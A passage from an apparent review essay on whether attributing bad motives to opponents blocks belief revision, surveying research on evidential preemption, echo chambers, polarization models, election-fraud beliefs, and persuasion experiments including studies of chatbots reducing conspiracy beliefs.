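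The other defence is that the razor makes people more charitable, and so more willing to share evidence and listen to a reply. Ballantyne and Ditto think this may happen, but they give reasons why it may not. Experiments by Fein and Hilton in the 1990s found that people who are actively considering several possible motives for someone's behaviour like that person less and are less inclined to take their word at face value. A rule that tells people to consider whether an opponent is wicked or merely confused could put them in this state. An opponent with bad motives can also exploit the rule by pretending to be ill-informed.

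Following the razor may not make people revise their beliefs much more. In the smoking example, suppose the wife thinks the source is equally likely to be honest or incompetent, and that an incompetent source asserts H half the time, whether or not H is true. One assertion then raises her probability for H from 0.2 to 0.32, compared with 0.27 when the alternative to honesty was self-interest. Assuming incompetence instead of self-interest therefore does little to restore trust in testimony. If the razor helps, it is more likely to do so by keeping people in a conversation where they hear arguments they can check.

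Ballantyne and Ditto conclude that people need to get better at telling malice from stupidity, and that a rule favouring either explanation will cause mistakes. They retell Joe Biden's story of complaining to a Senate colleague, Mike Mansfield, in the 1970s that Senator Jesse Helms cared nothing for disabled people. Mansfield told him that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy after reading about him in a newspaper, and advised Biden to question other people's judgement but never their motives. Biden took the general advice to heart, but it was the adoption that showed he had been wrong about Helms.

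### Warnings about the other side

Such information is less likely to correct a mistaken suspicion when someone has already warned the listener against it. The philosopher Endre Begby studies evidential pre-emption, in which a speaker makes a claim and warns people that opponents will tell them something different. The speaker need not give a reason to ignore those opponents. Begby's example is a 2015 broadcast in which the pundit Bill O'Reilly said wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly predicted that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, and told viewers the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business.

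*Evidential Preemption* (Begby 2021) considers a speaker who makes a claim and warns listeners what opponents will say. Begby argues that anyone with good reason to believe the claim also has good reason to believe the warning. When opponents later say what the speaker predicted, the listener has already taken it into account, so it has little further effect on her. Begby calls this "epistemic inoculation" and thinks the listener may be entirely rational. He expects it to work best where people already have some idea of why the other side would want to misinform them. Attributing malice or self-interest to opponents gives people such an explanation.

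Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that a warning that others will disagree should make the listener less confident in the speaker. If a stranger tells you that it is 2 p.m. and adds that other people may say it is 4, you should trust him less than if he had said only that it was 2. A professor of constitutional law who warns you about what others will say may give you reason to ignore the patrons of your local bar, but only because you already had reason to think she knew more than they did. Her warning can't cancel the opinion of an equally eminent colleague. According to Butzer, a rational listener lowers her confidence when she first learns of the dissent, so she does not need to lower it again when she meets the dissenters.

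Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, raised a related objection. He imagined two equally good experts, each ready to warn you against the other, with a coin toss deciding which you meet first. It would be absurd, he argued, for your final belief to depend on the coin. Begby agreed about this case but maintained that a warning carries real weight when you have good reason to trust the first speaker and know nothing about the second. Butzer replies that even then, you have learned that an apparently sincere person disagrees, and you should give that disagreement some weight immediately, even if only a little.

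Butzer has the stronger argument, but he deals only with warnings that mention a disagreement. Begby also describes warnings that discredit the source, and these can contain new information. If a colleague who has seen Colin's contract tells Ruth that his bonus depends on denying the risk, Ruth should discount what Colin says. If the colleague is only guessing because Colin denies the risk, Ruth has learned nothing about Colin. To find out which is true, she would have to ask how her colleague knows, and people seldom ask when a warning comes from a friend and fits what they already think.

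A whole community can warn its members in this way. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two structures that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices because nobody has included them, as when someone gets the news from friends who all read the same things. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. To belong, they must accept a set of core beliefs, including some that justify trusting insiders far more than outsiders.

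Exposure to missing arguments can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen draws on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. According to their analysis, Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and explained opposing views in ways that cast doubt on the integrity of anyone who held them. A listener who accepted this had reason to think that people who disagreed with Limbaugh were morally unsound, and their disagreement was only what the listener already expected.

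Nguyen describes how trust in insiders and distrust of outsiders reinforce each other. As long as trusted insiders say that outsiders are dishonest, members will distrust outsiders, and as long as they do, nothing they hear from outside will lower their trust in insiders. The wife in the smoking example could in principle have learned from, say, an independent chemist that her source was honest, but not if her friends had persuaded her that the same firms paid all independent chemists. Nguyen thinks it wrong to treat members of an echo chamber as mere sheep, because they may otherwise reason well and some grew up in one. His argument explains how distrust can prevent its own correction, but it does not establish how many people are in this position.

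### When honest people distrust each other

Tobacco executives did try to mislead people. O'Connor and Weatherall instead study what happens when everyone is honest but people distrust those who disagree with them. They begin with a dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. Some patients and physicians believe that the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and needs long treatment. Most physicians disagree, citing randomized trials in which long treatment gave no benefit. Supporters of long treatment often say that industry or insurance companies have swayed the doctors who reject it, and those doctors regard the supporters as quacks. Allen Steere, the rheumatologist who identified the disease, was receiving death threats by the 1990s. As far as O'Connor and Weatherall can tell, most physicians on both sides want to find the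 truth and help patients.

Their model is a computer simulation of a small scientific community in which each scientist chooses between two treatments, A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) that B is better. In each round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, and the rest use A, which yields no new information because its success rate is already known. Everyone sees all the results.

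If the scientists trust one another completely, they always reach a consensus, usually the correct one. O'Connor and Weatherall then make each scientist doubt results that come from people with different credences. When Ian reports evidence E to Jill, she updates by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

new credence in H = Pr(H | E) × t + Pr(H | not E) × (1 − t)

Here H is the claim that B is better, and t is Jill's confidence that the evidence Ian reports is real. Her confidence depends on how far apart their credences are:

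t = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − Pr(E))

The distance between Jill's and Ian's credences is d, and Pr(E) is the probability she gave to the evidence before he reported it. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a follow-up, describes the multiplier m as the strength of mistrust. If Jill and Ian agree exactly, t is 1 and she accepts his report in full. If d × m reaches 1, t equals Pr(E) and his report has no effect on her. If m is 2, she ignores anyone whose credence differs from hers by 0.5 or more.

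A small gap can grow in this model even though everyone sees the same results. O'Connor and Weatherall describe two scientists with credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The first tries B ten times, sees seven successes, and moves to 0.88. The second also moves toward B, but discounts the report and reaches only 0.45. Their beliefs are now 0.43 apart instead of 0.30, so the second scientist will trust the next report less. The first scientist can become almost certain while the second does not.

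Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40 percent of simulations ended in a correct consensus, 10 percent in a false one, and 50 percent in a permanent split. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings one includes. The more informative result is that stronger mistrust produced more splits and left more scientists with the false belief when a split occurred.

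In another version of the model, scientists who disagree strongly enough expect each other to mislead. A scientist who hears strong evidence for B from someone she deeply distrusts then becomes *less* confident in B. This is closer to malicious attribution, since she treats the speaker's claims as evidence against what they assert. Splits became slightly more common, and the doubters' credences fell below 0.01.

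A permanent split occurs only if scientists completely mistrust each other once their beliefs are far enough apart. With m at 1 or lower, they always influence each other a little and eventually agree, though with m at 1 this took two to three times as long on average as when they trusted each other fully. This suggests that someone who imputes bad motives to opponents and discounts their reports may still come round slowly, but someone who gives those reports no weight can stay wrong forever, even if the opponents are honest and keep producing good evidence.

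O'Connor and Weatherall say the earlier model most like theirs is one by the philosopher Erik Olsson (2013). His agents also investigate the world and adjust their trust in each other according to whether they agree, and they can become polarized. But they tell each other only what they believe, so a suspicious listener has only testimony to judge. The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model share unbiased data and still polarize, so showing people the evidence does not solve the problem if they doubt it is real.

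Mistrust helps when some sources really are biased. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a similar model by Holman and Bruner (2015), which includes an agent who always tests the worse option and gets inflated results, as an industry scientist might. This agent misleads the community. The other scientists do considerably better if they can give less weight to sources whose results seem improbable to them. Even then, the biased agent wins over a few scientists, who afterwards find its results plausible.

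Neither model can therefore show whether people in a real dispute should trust each other more, because that depends on how many of the sources are like the tobacco committee. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that people should be wary of a source whose results persistently differ from most other sources' results, rather than one whose beliefs differ from their own. They also suggest having neutral researchers review the evidence on Lyme disease, since each camp would have less reason to distrust them. The models show how a split could arise without bias or bribery, but real scientists use many other clues to decide whom to believe.

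### A test with beliefs about election fraud

The smoking example shows that a rational person could become more suspicious because of a disagreement. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Matt Jones and Tor Wager examined whether a similar calculation describes how people actually came to suspect their opponents of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election.

Neuroscience News' *The Key to Debunking False Beliefs Is by Addressing Underlying Belief Systems* describes a survey of 1,642 Americans on November 4, 2020, while six key states were still counting votes. Participants reported which candidate they wanted to win and how strongly, how likely he was to win the true vote, and how likely fraud was to affect the outcome. The researchers then showed each person a map, chosen at random, on which either Joe Biden or Donald Trump had won, and asked about fraud again. Democrats and Republicans both believed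 more strongly in fraud when their candidate lost on the map and less strongly when he won. The effect was larger for people with stronger preferences, and about a third of the sample blamed a hypothetical loss almost entirely on fraud.

This need not be wishful thinking. In an invented example, a voter is 80 percent sure that her candidate will win the true vote, and sees a 20 percent chance of fraud that would hand the result to his opponent. If he then loses, she should raise her probability of fraud from 20 percent to about 56 percent. A voter who shares her view of fraud but gives the candidate only a 20 percent chance of winning the true vote should raise it to about 24 percent. The two react very differently to the same result because they had different expectations about the true vote.

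Botvinik-Nezer and her colleagues built a Bayesian model on the same principle, using each person's beliefs about how likely fraud was, who would win the true vote, and whom fraud would benefit. Without any information about which candidate people wanted to win, the model accurately predicted how their beliefs about fraud would change. It predicted these changes better than models in which people believe what they want to be true.

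The calculation also shows how the accusation protects the belief behind it. If the first voter ruled out fraud, a loss would prove to her that her candidate had not won the true vote. Because she thinks fraud is possible, she still sees a 44 percent chance that he did. Wager describes this as a short circuit between the evidence and people's belief about who really won. In this case, imputing bad conduct to opponents does block revision, and it may also be a rational response given what people already believed.

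Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2022) describe the participants' reasoning as "rational inference from biased prior beliefs" in a conference abstract, *A Belief Systems Analysis of Fraud Beliefs Following the 2020 U.S. Election*. Partisans tended to think both that their own candidate should win and that any fraud would come from the other side. Wanting their candidate to win may have helped produce those beliefs, in which case motivated reasoning had influenced them before the survey began. The participants were also reacting to a hypothetical map, but according to PsyPost, a study that questioned voters five times found the same pattern after the real result, with belief in a conspiracy by the other party rising among Trump voters and falling among Biden voters.

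*Examining false beliefs about voter fraud* reports a survey taken three days after news organizations declared Biden the winner. Most of the Trump voters surveyed believed that fraud was widespread and that Trump had won. The belief was especially common among those who knew more about politics and followed the election news more closely, so ignorance does not explain it well. But a majority would probably have accepted Biden's victory if Trump had conceded or lost his legal challenges. A concession would have gone against Trump's own interest, so it would have been credible even to people who had stopped believing the other side.

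## The case that the imputation changes little

Imputing bad motives to opponents may have little effect on what people learn from them, although both critics and defenders of the practice assume the effect is sizeable. Ruth may call Colin a liar because she disagrees with him, and then respond to his evidence much as she would have anyway. If so, persuading her to withdraw the accusation would not make her easier to convince.

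### Suspicion that starts with disagreement

Reeder and colleagues' 2005 research on the Iraq war supports the idea that disagreement comes before suspicion of motives. *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?* quotes the abstract, which reports that war opponents suspected the president's motives and that respondents showed a similar bias when they explained the attitudes of ordinary citizens. Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?* quotes press coverage of the research, which reported that both camps thought ethics and principle motivated people who agreed with them, and narrow self-interest motivated people who didn't. The respondents could not have known why millions of strangers held their views, and knew little more than which of them agreed with their own, so the disagreement itself probably produced the suspicion.

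In a further study of issues such as abortion and gay marriage, the bias appeared mainly among people highly involved in the issue. These people would probably be hard to persuade even if they thought well of their opponents, because they have had more time to collect reasons for their view. People who impute bad motives would therefore be more stubborn than people who don't, even if the imputation had no effect. This may partly explain why the voters in the study by Schwalbe and colleagues who thought worst of the other side were also the most loyal to their candidate.

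But the respondents had formed their own opinions about the war, and some may have opposed it because they already distrusted the president. A suspicion that begins as a by-product can also have effects later, as when Ruth discounted Colin's argument.

### Stupid more than evil

If seeing bad motives in opponents were what kept people from learning from them, one might expect bad motives to be people's main complaint about their opponents. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) tested this in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, which reports four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants rated both political sides from 1 to 7 on twelve negative descriptions, six about intelligence, such as "illogical" and "don't appreciate facts", and six about morality, such as "have bad intentions" and "willing to harm others". In the second study, North Carolinians used these descriptions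 to explain how each side had just voted on six amendments to the state constitution. The third study used a nationally representative sample.

| | Opponents: unintelligent | Opponents: immoral | Gap | Own side: unintelligent | Own side: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 4.44 | 3.67 | 0.77 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| Study 2 | 4.18 | 3.19 | 0.99 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| Study 3 | 4.35 | 3.98 | 0.37 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
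| Study 4 | 4.87 | 4.18 | 0.69 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

Both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral in every study, which contradicts the columnist Charles Krauthammer's remark that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Malice is still a common charge, even if it may not be the main one. In the representative sample, where the gap was smallest, opponents scored 3.98 for immorality, almost exactly the middle of the scale and more than two points above people's ratings of their own side.

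A Pew poll that Hartman and colleagues discuss produced the opposite ranking. Fifty-five percent of Republicans said Democrats were more immoral than the average American, and 36 percent said they were more unintelligent. Among Democrats rating Republicans, the figures were 47 and 38 percent. Hartman and colleagues suspect that the comparison with an "average American" confused people, since about half of Americans lean toward the other side, but they leave the discrepancy for future research.

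The studies also don't measure attributions of self-interest, because none of the twelve descriptions mentions money or power. One description they count under intelligence, "can't be reasoned with", could apply to a fanatic as well as a fool. It also wouldn't help Colin much if Ruth thought him a fool instead of a liar, since the smoker discounted an incompetent source too. The results are evidence against the claim that attributing malice in particular closes people's minds, but contempt in general might still do so.

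### Evidence from the other side

A more direct approach is to give people evidence from someone they have reason to distrust and see whether they respond. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has run or reanalysed many such experiments. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2019, a draft of the book published in 2022) argues that people of all political views respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. The typical shift is about 5 percentage points, and between a third and a half of it remains ten days later.

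In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby asked one group to read an opinion piece by Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, while a control group read nothing. Paul proposed a flat income tax of 14.5 percent, called the tax authority a "rogue agency" and, in Coppock's view, offered little strong evidence. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment with about 1,000 people recruited online and repeated it with journalists, lawyers, congressional staff and other policy professionals. Among the professionals who read nothing, Democrats and Republicans were about 2.5 points apart. The article moved readers from both parties toward a flat tax by half a point to a full point. They report that five such articles moved readers about half a point on average and that the effect lasted at least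 a month.

A Democrat could easily have suspected Paul of writing to win votes or please rich donors. If such suspicions greatly weakened arguments, Democrats should have moved much less than Republicans. Across 20 experiments, Coppock (2016) also found no group that moved away from the information, whether he divided people by demographics, earlier opinions or both.

Coppock thinks researchers often miss this because they confuse persuasion with liking. He imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a wall on the Mexican border. Her liking for him drops from 90 to 8 on a 100-point scale, and her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1. But his argument also makes her notice some security problems, and her support for other border spending rises from 20 to 25. If asked whether he had persuaded her, she would probably say no.

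Two sides that revise their beliefs in parallel stay as far apart as they were. Ruth and Colin could each take in ten years of evidence, move in the same direction by the same amount each time, and still differ by 15 points. Each might conclude that the other never listens, and naive realism would then lead each to assume the other has a bad motive, even though both had been updating.

However, these experiments divide people by party, not by what they think of the writer's motives. Some Democrats may have thought Paul was sincere, and those who didn't may have changed their views less. Coppock also sets aside messages that mainly tell people which side supports a policy. In his example, such a message lowers support for the wall because the progressive infers that anything her uncle's side likes must be bad.

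*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared endorsements with factual information in ten experiments on masks and vaccines, with 85,191 responses from American adults. In October 2020, an endorsement from Donald Trump made Republicans more willing to take a COVID vaccine and Democrats less willing. The following April, endorsements from Barack Obama and Joe Biden lowered willingness among unvaccinated people in both parties. Facts about how well the vaccines worked either moved both parties by similar amounts or moved neither. These results are roughly what one would expect if people treat an endorsement as testimony and the facts as an argument.

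Real messages usually mix the two. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether loyalty to a leader stops people from taking in an argument against the leader's position. They used 48 messages on 24 policy issues, and told some participants that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view.

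Suppose that 40 percent of people support a policy, that a message alone raises support to 45 percent, and that the leader's opposition alone lowers it to 32. If people treat these as separate pieces of evidence, support among those who get both should be about 37 percent. If loyalty makes them ignore the message, support should stay at 32. The actual results fitted the first pattern. According to Rand in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, people considered both the leader's position and the argument, and the leader's position did not meaningfully weaken the argument's effect. This held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the result.

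Participants learned only the leader's position, without the justifications that partisan media would normally add. Nobody told them that the people behind the message were corrupt. So the experiment shows that people can take in an argument against their own side, but it does not test what happens when they think the person making it is acting in bad faith.

An experiment on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) did vary the source. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports that Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, on a scale from 0 to 10, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology rose by only 0.37 and 0.41 points when the message came from their own party. This suggests that people can distrust a messenger much more while changing their opinion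 only a little. But the effect on opinion may not be small for a single message, since 0.4 points is 4 percent of the scale and Coppock's typical message moves people by only about 5 percentage points.

### Less dislike, similar politics

Another way to test the case is to reduce hostility and see what else changes. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, did this in five experiments with 12,341 Americans. Using several methods, they reduced dislike of the other party by as much as it had grown over three decades. Scholars had expected such a reduction to make people tolerate fewer violations of democratic norms, be more open to compromise and excuse their own party's politicians less. The researchers found no evidence that many such political outcomes changed, including how people reacted to information about their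 own representatives in Congress. Only answers to general questions about relations with other people changed.

The result may not hold everywhere. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies. Researchers told a third of the participants that political opponents often have a lot in common and asked them to name at least three similarities. These participants' feelings toward their opponents warmed by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and they became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles and compromise. The exercise had no effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may have become too strong for an experiment to reduce, and that this is why American studies find it harmless. But Broockman and colleagues did reduce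 it, so this explanation doesn't fit their study.

The exercise might also have directly made people favour compromise. Someone who has just listed three things she shares with her opponents has learned that there is something to agree on, whether or not she likes them any better.

Both teams changed how people felt about their opponents, but such feelings are only loosely related to beliefs about opponents' motives. Ruth could warm to Colin after learning that he also has small children and still think he is paid to play down the risk. The outcomes also have little to do with updating beliefs, apart from the reactions to information about members of Congress. Broockman and colleagues therefore weaken the general assumption that hostility drives everything else in politics, but they do not test the specific claim about motives and belief revision.

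### Conversations with a chatbot

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because they are themselves accusations of malice. Someone who believes that officials murdered a president and hid the evidence can treat any official denial as part of the plot. Many researchers concluded that evidence could not change such a person's mind.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because the corrections were too short and too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who knows less. The researchers therefore had 2,190 American believers discuss a theory of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, which could answer each person's evidence in detail. Nieman Lab reports that belief in the chosen theory fell by 20 percent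 on average and that the effect had not diminished two months later. Belief fell even among people for whom the theory was an important part of their identity.

The believers accused officials. They may have listened to the chatbot because it was not an official, had no career to protect and had no obvious political side, so they had no motive to impute to it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", although a chatbot answered all of them. Among 955 people, confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims. The label made no significant difference. Of those told they had an expert, 45 percent later described their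 partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference using the same method on theories about COVID. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. They gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have called their partner neutral because it had persuaded them. But if perceived neutrality was the cause, what people think of a source can almost double its effect.

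Neither team gave participants a reason to think badly of their partner, but DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. Others read a stronger warning that added facts about Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Everyone then had a short conversation in which ChatGPT argued for the economists' view.

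Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning removed 28 percent of the effect (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40 percent). Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34.4 percent abandoned it without a warning and 22.1 percent after the stronger one. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more instead of withdrawing from the conversation.

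This is the best evidence in the group because the researchers assigned the accusation at random and measured belief before and after. It supports a moderate version of the case, since an accusation of bias made people harder to persuade but left most of the persuasive effect intact. Ruth's suspicion, at even odds, that Colin was a hired advocate reduced the effect of his argument by about two-thirds. The loss may have been smaller here partly because ChatGPT gave reasons that people could weigh for themselves. The average may also understate the effect on people who believed the warning, since only 76 to 80 percent of participants could later say correctly whether they had read about a bias and which one. Accusing a chatbot of learning from slanted sources is also milder than Ruth's charge that Colin knows the truth and lies about it.

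### Whether people read the message at all

These experiments all share a weakness. The researchers paid people to take part and showed them the message, but outside a survey, Ruth can see Colin's name on an article and close the page without reading it.

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss this problem with Coppock's book. John Sides observes that survey experiments force people to consume information, while opinion polls show the parties moving apart on many issues. Andrew Little sees no contradiction, since partisans who would respond to the same information in the same way will still diverge if they see different information. Jamie Druckman adds that Coppock does not study how people search for information, where motivated reasoning could also operate.

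An experiment that has everyone read an article could miss the effect of suspicion on who would choose to read it. Suppose the article moves every reader by 5 points. If 60 percent of the people who trust its author read it, their average opinion moves by 3 points. If only 20 percent of those who think the author corrupt read it, their average moves by 1 point. A researcher who gave the article to everyone would see both groups move by 5 points and conclude that suspicion had no effect, although in ordinary life it had reduced the article's influence on the suspicious group by two-thirds.

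Some evidence suggests that suspicion does reduce exposure to opposing views. In Schwalbe and colleagues' study, people who thought their opponents especially biased were less likely to choose a book favouring the other candidate, though this is only a correlation. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the stronger warning reduced people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 standard deviations. This result is causal, but the researchers measured only stated willingness. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 47.5 percent of people dropped out when they expected an expert, compared with 42.7 percent when they expected an AI, though some people may simply prefer not to have a human correct them. The label still made no significant difference when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged.

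How much people lose by avoiding the other side depends on what they would have read or heard. In the vaccine study by Gollwitzer and colleagues, people who opened fewer links missed little, but the links led to short texts. A detailed conversation about someone's own reasons can have a far larger effect. The effects of a single message also tend to fade, so lasting change may require people to return to a source repeatedly, which they are less likely to do if they think it corrupt.

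People whose work requires them to read their opponents have a harder time avoiding them. If Ruth's institute asks her to review everything Colin's company publishes about safety, she is more like a survey participant than an ordinary voter. Her opinion of his motives can affect only how she weighs what she reads.

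## Experiments that give a source a bad motive

Researchers can test whether people's opinion of a speaker's motives affects whether they believe him by giving everyone the same claim and varying only what they learn about him.

Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment of this kind that she ran with the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. Major changes might ruin the company's finances, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the river. The description left participants neutral. They then received part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

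The researchers gave participants one of two reasons to doubt the speaker. Some learned that he had past ties to environmental interests, so he might sincerely hold a skewed view of the facts. Wood calls this a knowledge bias, and it resembles an ideological attribution. Others learned that he was speaking to environmentalists and to businessmen who depended on tourism, so he might be telling voters what they wanted to hear. She calls this a reporting bias, which resembles a self-interest attribution.

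Either suspicion made the candidate less persuasive than he was when he had past ties to industry or was speaking to the company's own workers. Participants thought the candidate with the environmental past was sincere but doubted that he saw the facts clearly. They thought the candidate who agreed with his audience was insincere. Colin may therefore damage Ruth's credibility by blaming her circle for her opinion, even if he grants that she means what she says.

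Wood proposes that people first ask why a speaker took a position, then whether the reason makes him biased, and only then whether to agree. If he speaks against both his past and his audience, listeners can't use either to explain his position, so they are more likely to conclude that the facts led him to it. She lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and were more persuasive than speakers who confirmed them.

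However, a gap between these two kinds of speaker could arise because suspicion weakens one or because surprise strengthens the other. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that also included a speaker about whom people had no expectations. The speaker who confirmed expectations seemed slightly less credible than that speaker but was equally persuasive, so suspicion did not reduce persuasion in that experiment.

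Wood also suspected that the pattern might not hold when listeners strongly disagree with the speaker. If the head of Ruth's own institute announced that the risk was tiny, Ruth might look for a hidden reason instead of concluding that he said so because of the facts.

### Biased or dishonest

Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy*, review later research on a similar distinction. People consider a source biased if they think it sees things in a skewed way, and untrustworthy if they think it is dishonest. Each judgement can independently make a source less credible and less persuasive. Researchers had often overlooked bias or confused it with dishonesty.

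Wallace and colleagues report that when a source changes sides, how surprising people find the switch and how persuasive they find the new message can depend on whether they had thought the source biased or dishonest. A likely reason is that people expect a biased person to hold his view consistently, so they may think that only strong evidence could have changed his mind, whereas they may expect a liar to change his story. Ruth might pay attention when Colin becomes worried if she thinks he is a sincere optimist, but wonder what he hopes to gain if she thinks he is a liar.

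This depends on whether Ruth thinks she knows why Colin lies. The mayoral candidate gained credibility by telling company workers what they didn't want to hear, even though voters might expect a politician to flatter his audience. Similarly, if Ruth thinks Colin lies only to protect his share price, a statement that would lower the price should still impress her. If she thinks he is dishonest in general, she has no such way to tell when he is being truthful.

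### Funding, fraud and sloppy work

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared attacks on a scientist's motives with attacks on his competence and his data. They asked 439 American college students and then 199 adults from 39 states to judge scientific claims that were either invented or unfamiliar. Each claim came from a named scientist. In one, a Dr. Martinez of the University of Oklahoma claimed that a chemical in Gold Bond foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

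Participants saw six claims without comment and six that were each followed by a different kind of one-sentence criticism. They rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist. The researchers compared each rating of a criticized claim with the average rating of the same claim without criticism.

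The table shows how far support fell. Cohen's d is the average fall divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The descriptions in the table are the ones for Dr. Martinez, but the numbers cover all twelve claims.

| What participants learned | Students: fall | Students: d | Adults: fall | Adults: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
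| He fabricated some of the data in this research | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| He fabricated some of the data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over 8 years | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| His university had a reputation for very low standards | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Many researchers in his field thought him sloppy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

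The first four criticisms lowered support by amounts that did not differ significantly from one another. The last two had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the data to lower support the most, but criticism about a consulting fee lowered it about as much. For one of the claims, the average rating without criticism was 3.03, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. A 0.6-point loss of support would move the average participant from leaning toward that claim to leaning against it.

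Someone who learns that a scientist made up data for a study should give that study little or no weight. The consulting fee lowered support 84 percent as much as fabricated data did among students, and more than fabricated data did among adults. On average, then, participants gave a paid consultant's finding about as little credit as a partly fabricated one. The smoker in the earlier example, by contrast, still gave some weight to a source she half suspected of self-interest.

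Critical sentences about sloppiness and low standards made little difference to participants' ratings. This suggests that when participants did lower their ratings, it wasn't only because a critical sentence seemed to call for it.

Participants saw only a name and a claim and had to rely on the scientist's word, so it makes sense that the scientist's motives mattered a great deal. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot, by contrast, gave detailed reasons, and most of its effect remained even after the stronger warning about its bias.

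The participants also had no reason to doubt the criticism, which the questionnaire presented as fact. Ruth's remark about Colin's share price comes from an opponent, so listeners may also wonder about her motives. Even so, Fradera (2018) points out in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques* that critics can allege or imply a conflict of interest fairly easily. Finding a real flaw in a study takes more work, and in these experiments it was no more effective.

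### Listeners with little at stake

Barnes and colleagues chose claims that nobody would already have a firm opinion about, and the participants had no reason to care whether, for example, foot powder prevents cancer. The people who read about the polluted river were also neutral. Both groups are more like a bystander listening to Ruth and Colin than like Ruth or Colin.

People with little at stake may pay unusual attention to who is speaking. Chaiken (1980) contrasts readers who work through a message in detail with readers who use an easier cue, such as the identity of the source, to decide whether to accept its conclusion. Wood drew on this idea to predict that people would judge a message mainly by its source if the topic didn't involve them and their opinion had no foreseeable consequences. Ruth has spent years on AI risk and would probably read Colin's argument more closely than a student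 reads a sentence about foot powder, so experiments with uninvolved readers may exaggerate how much his motives would affect her.

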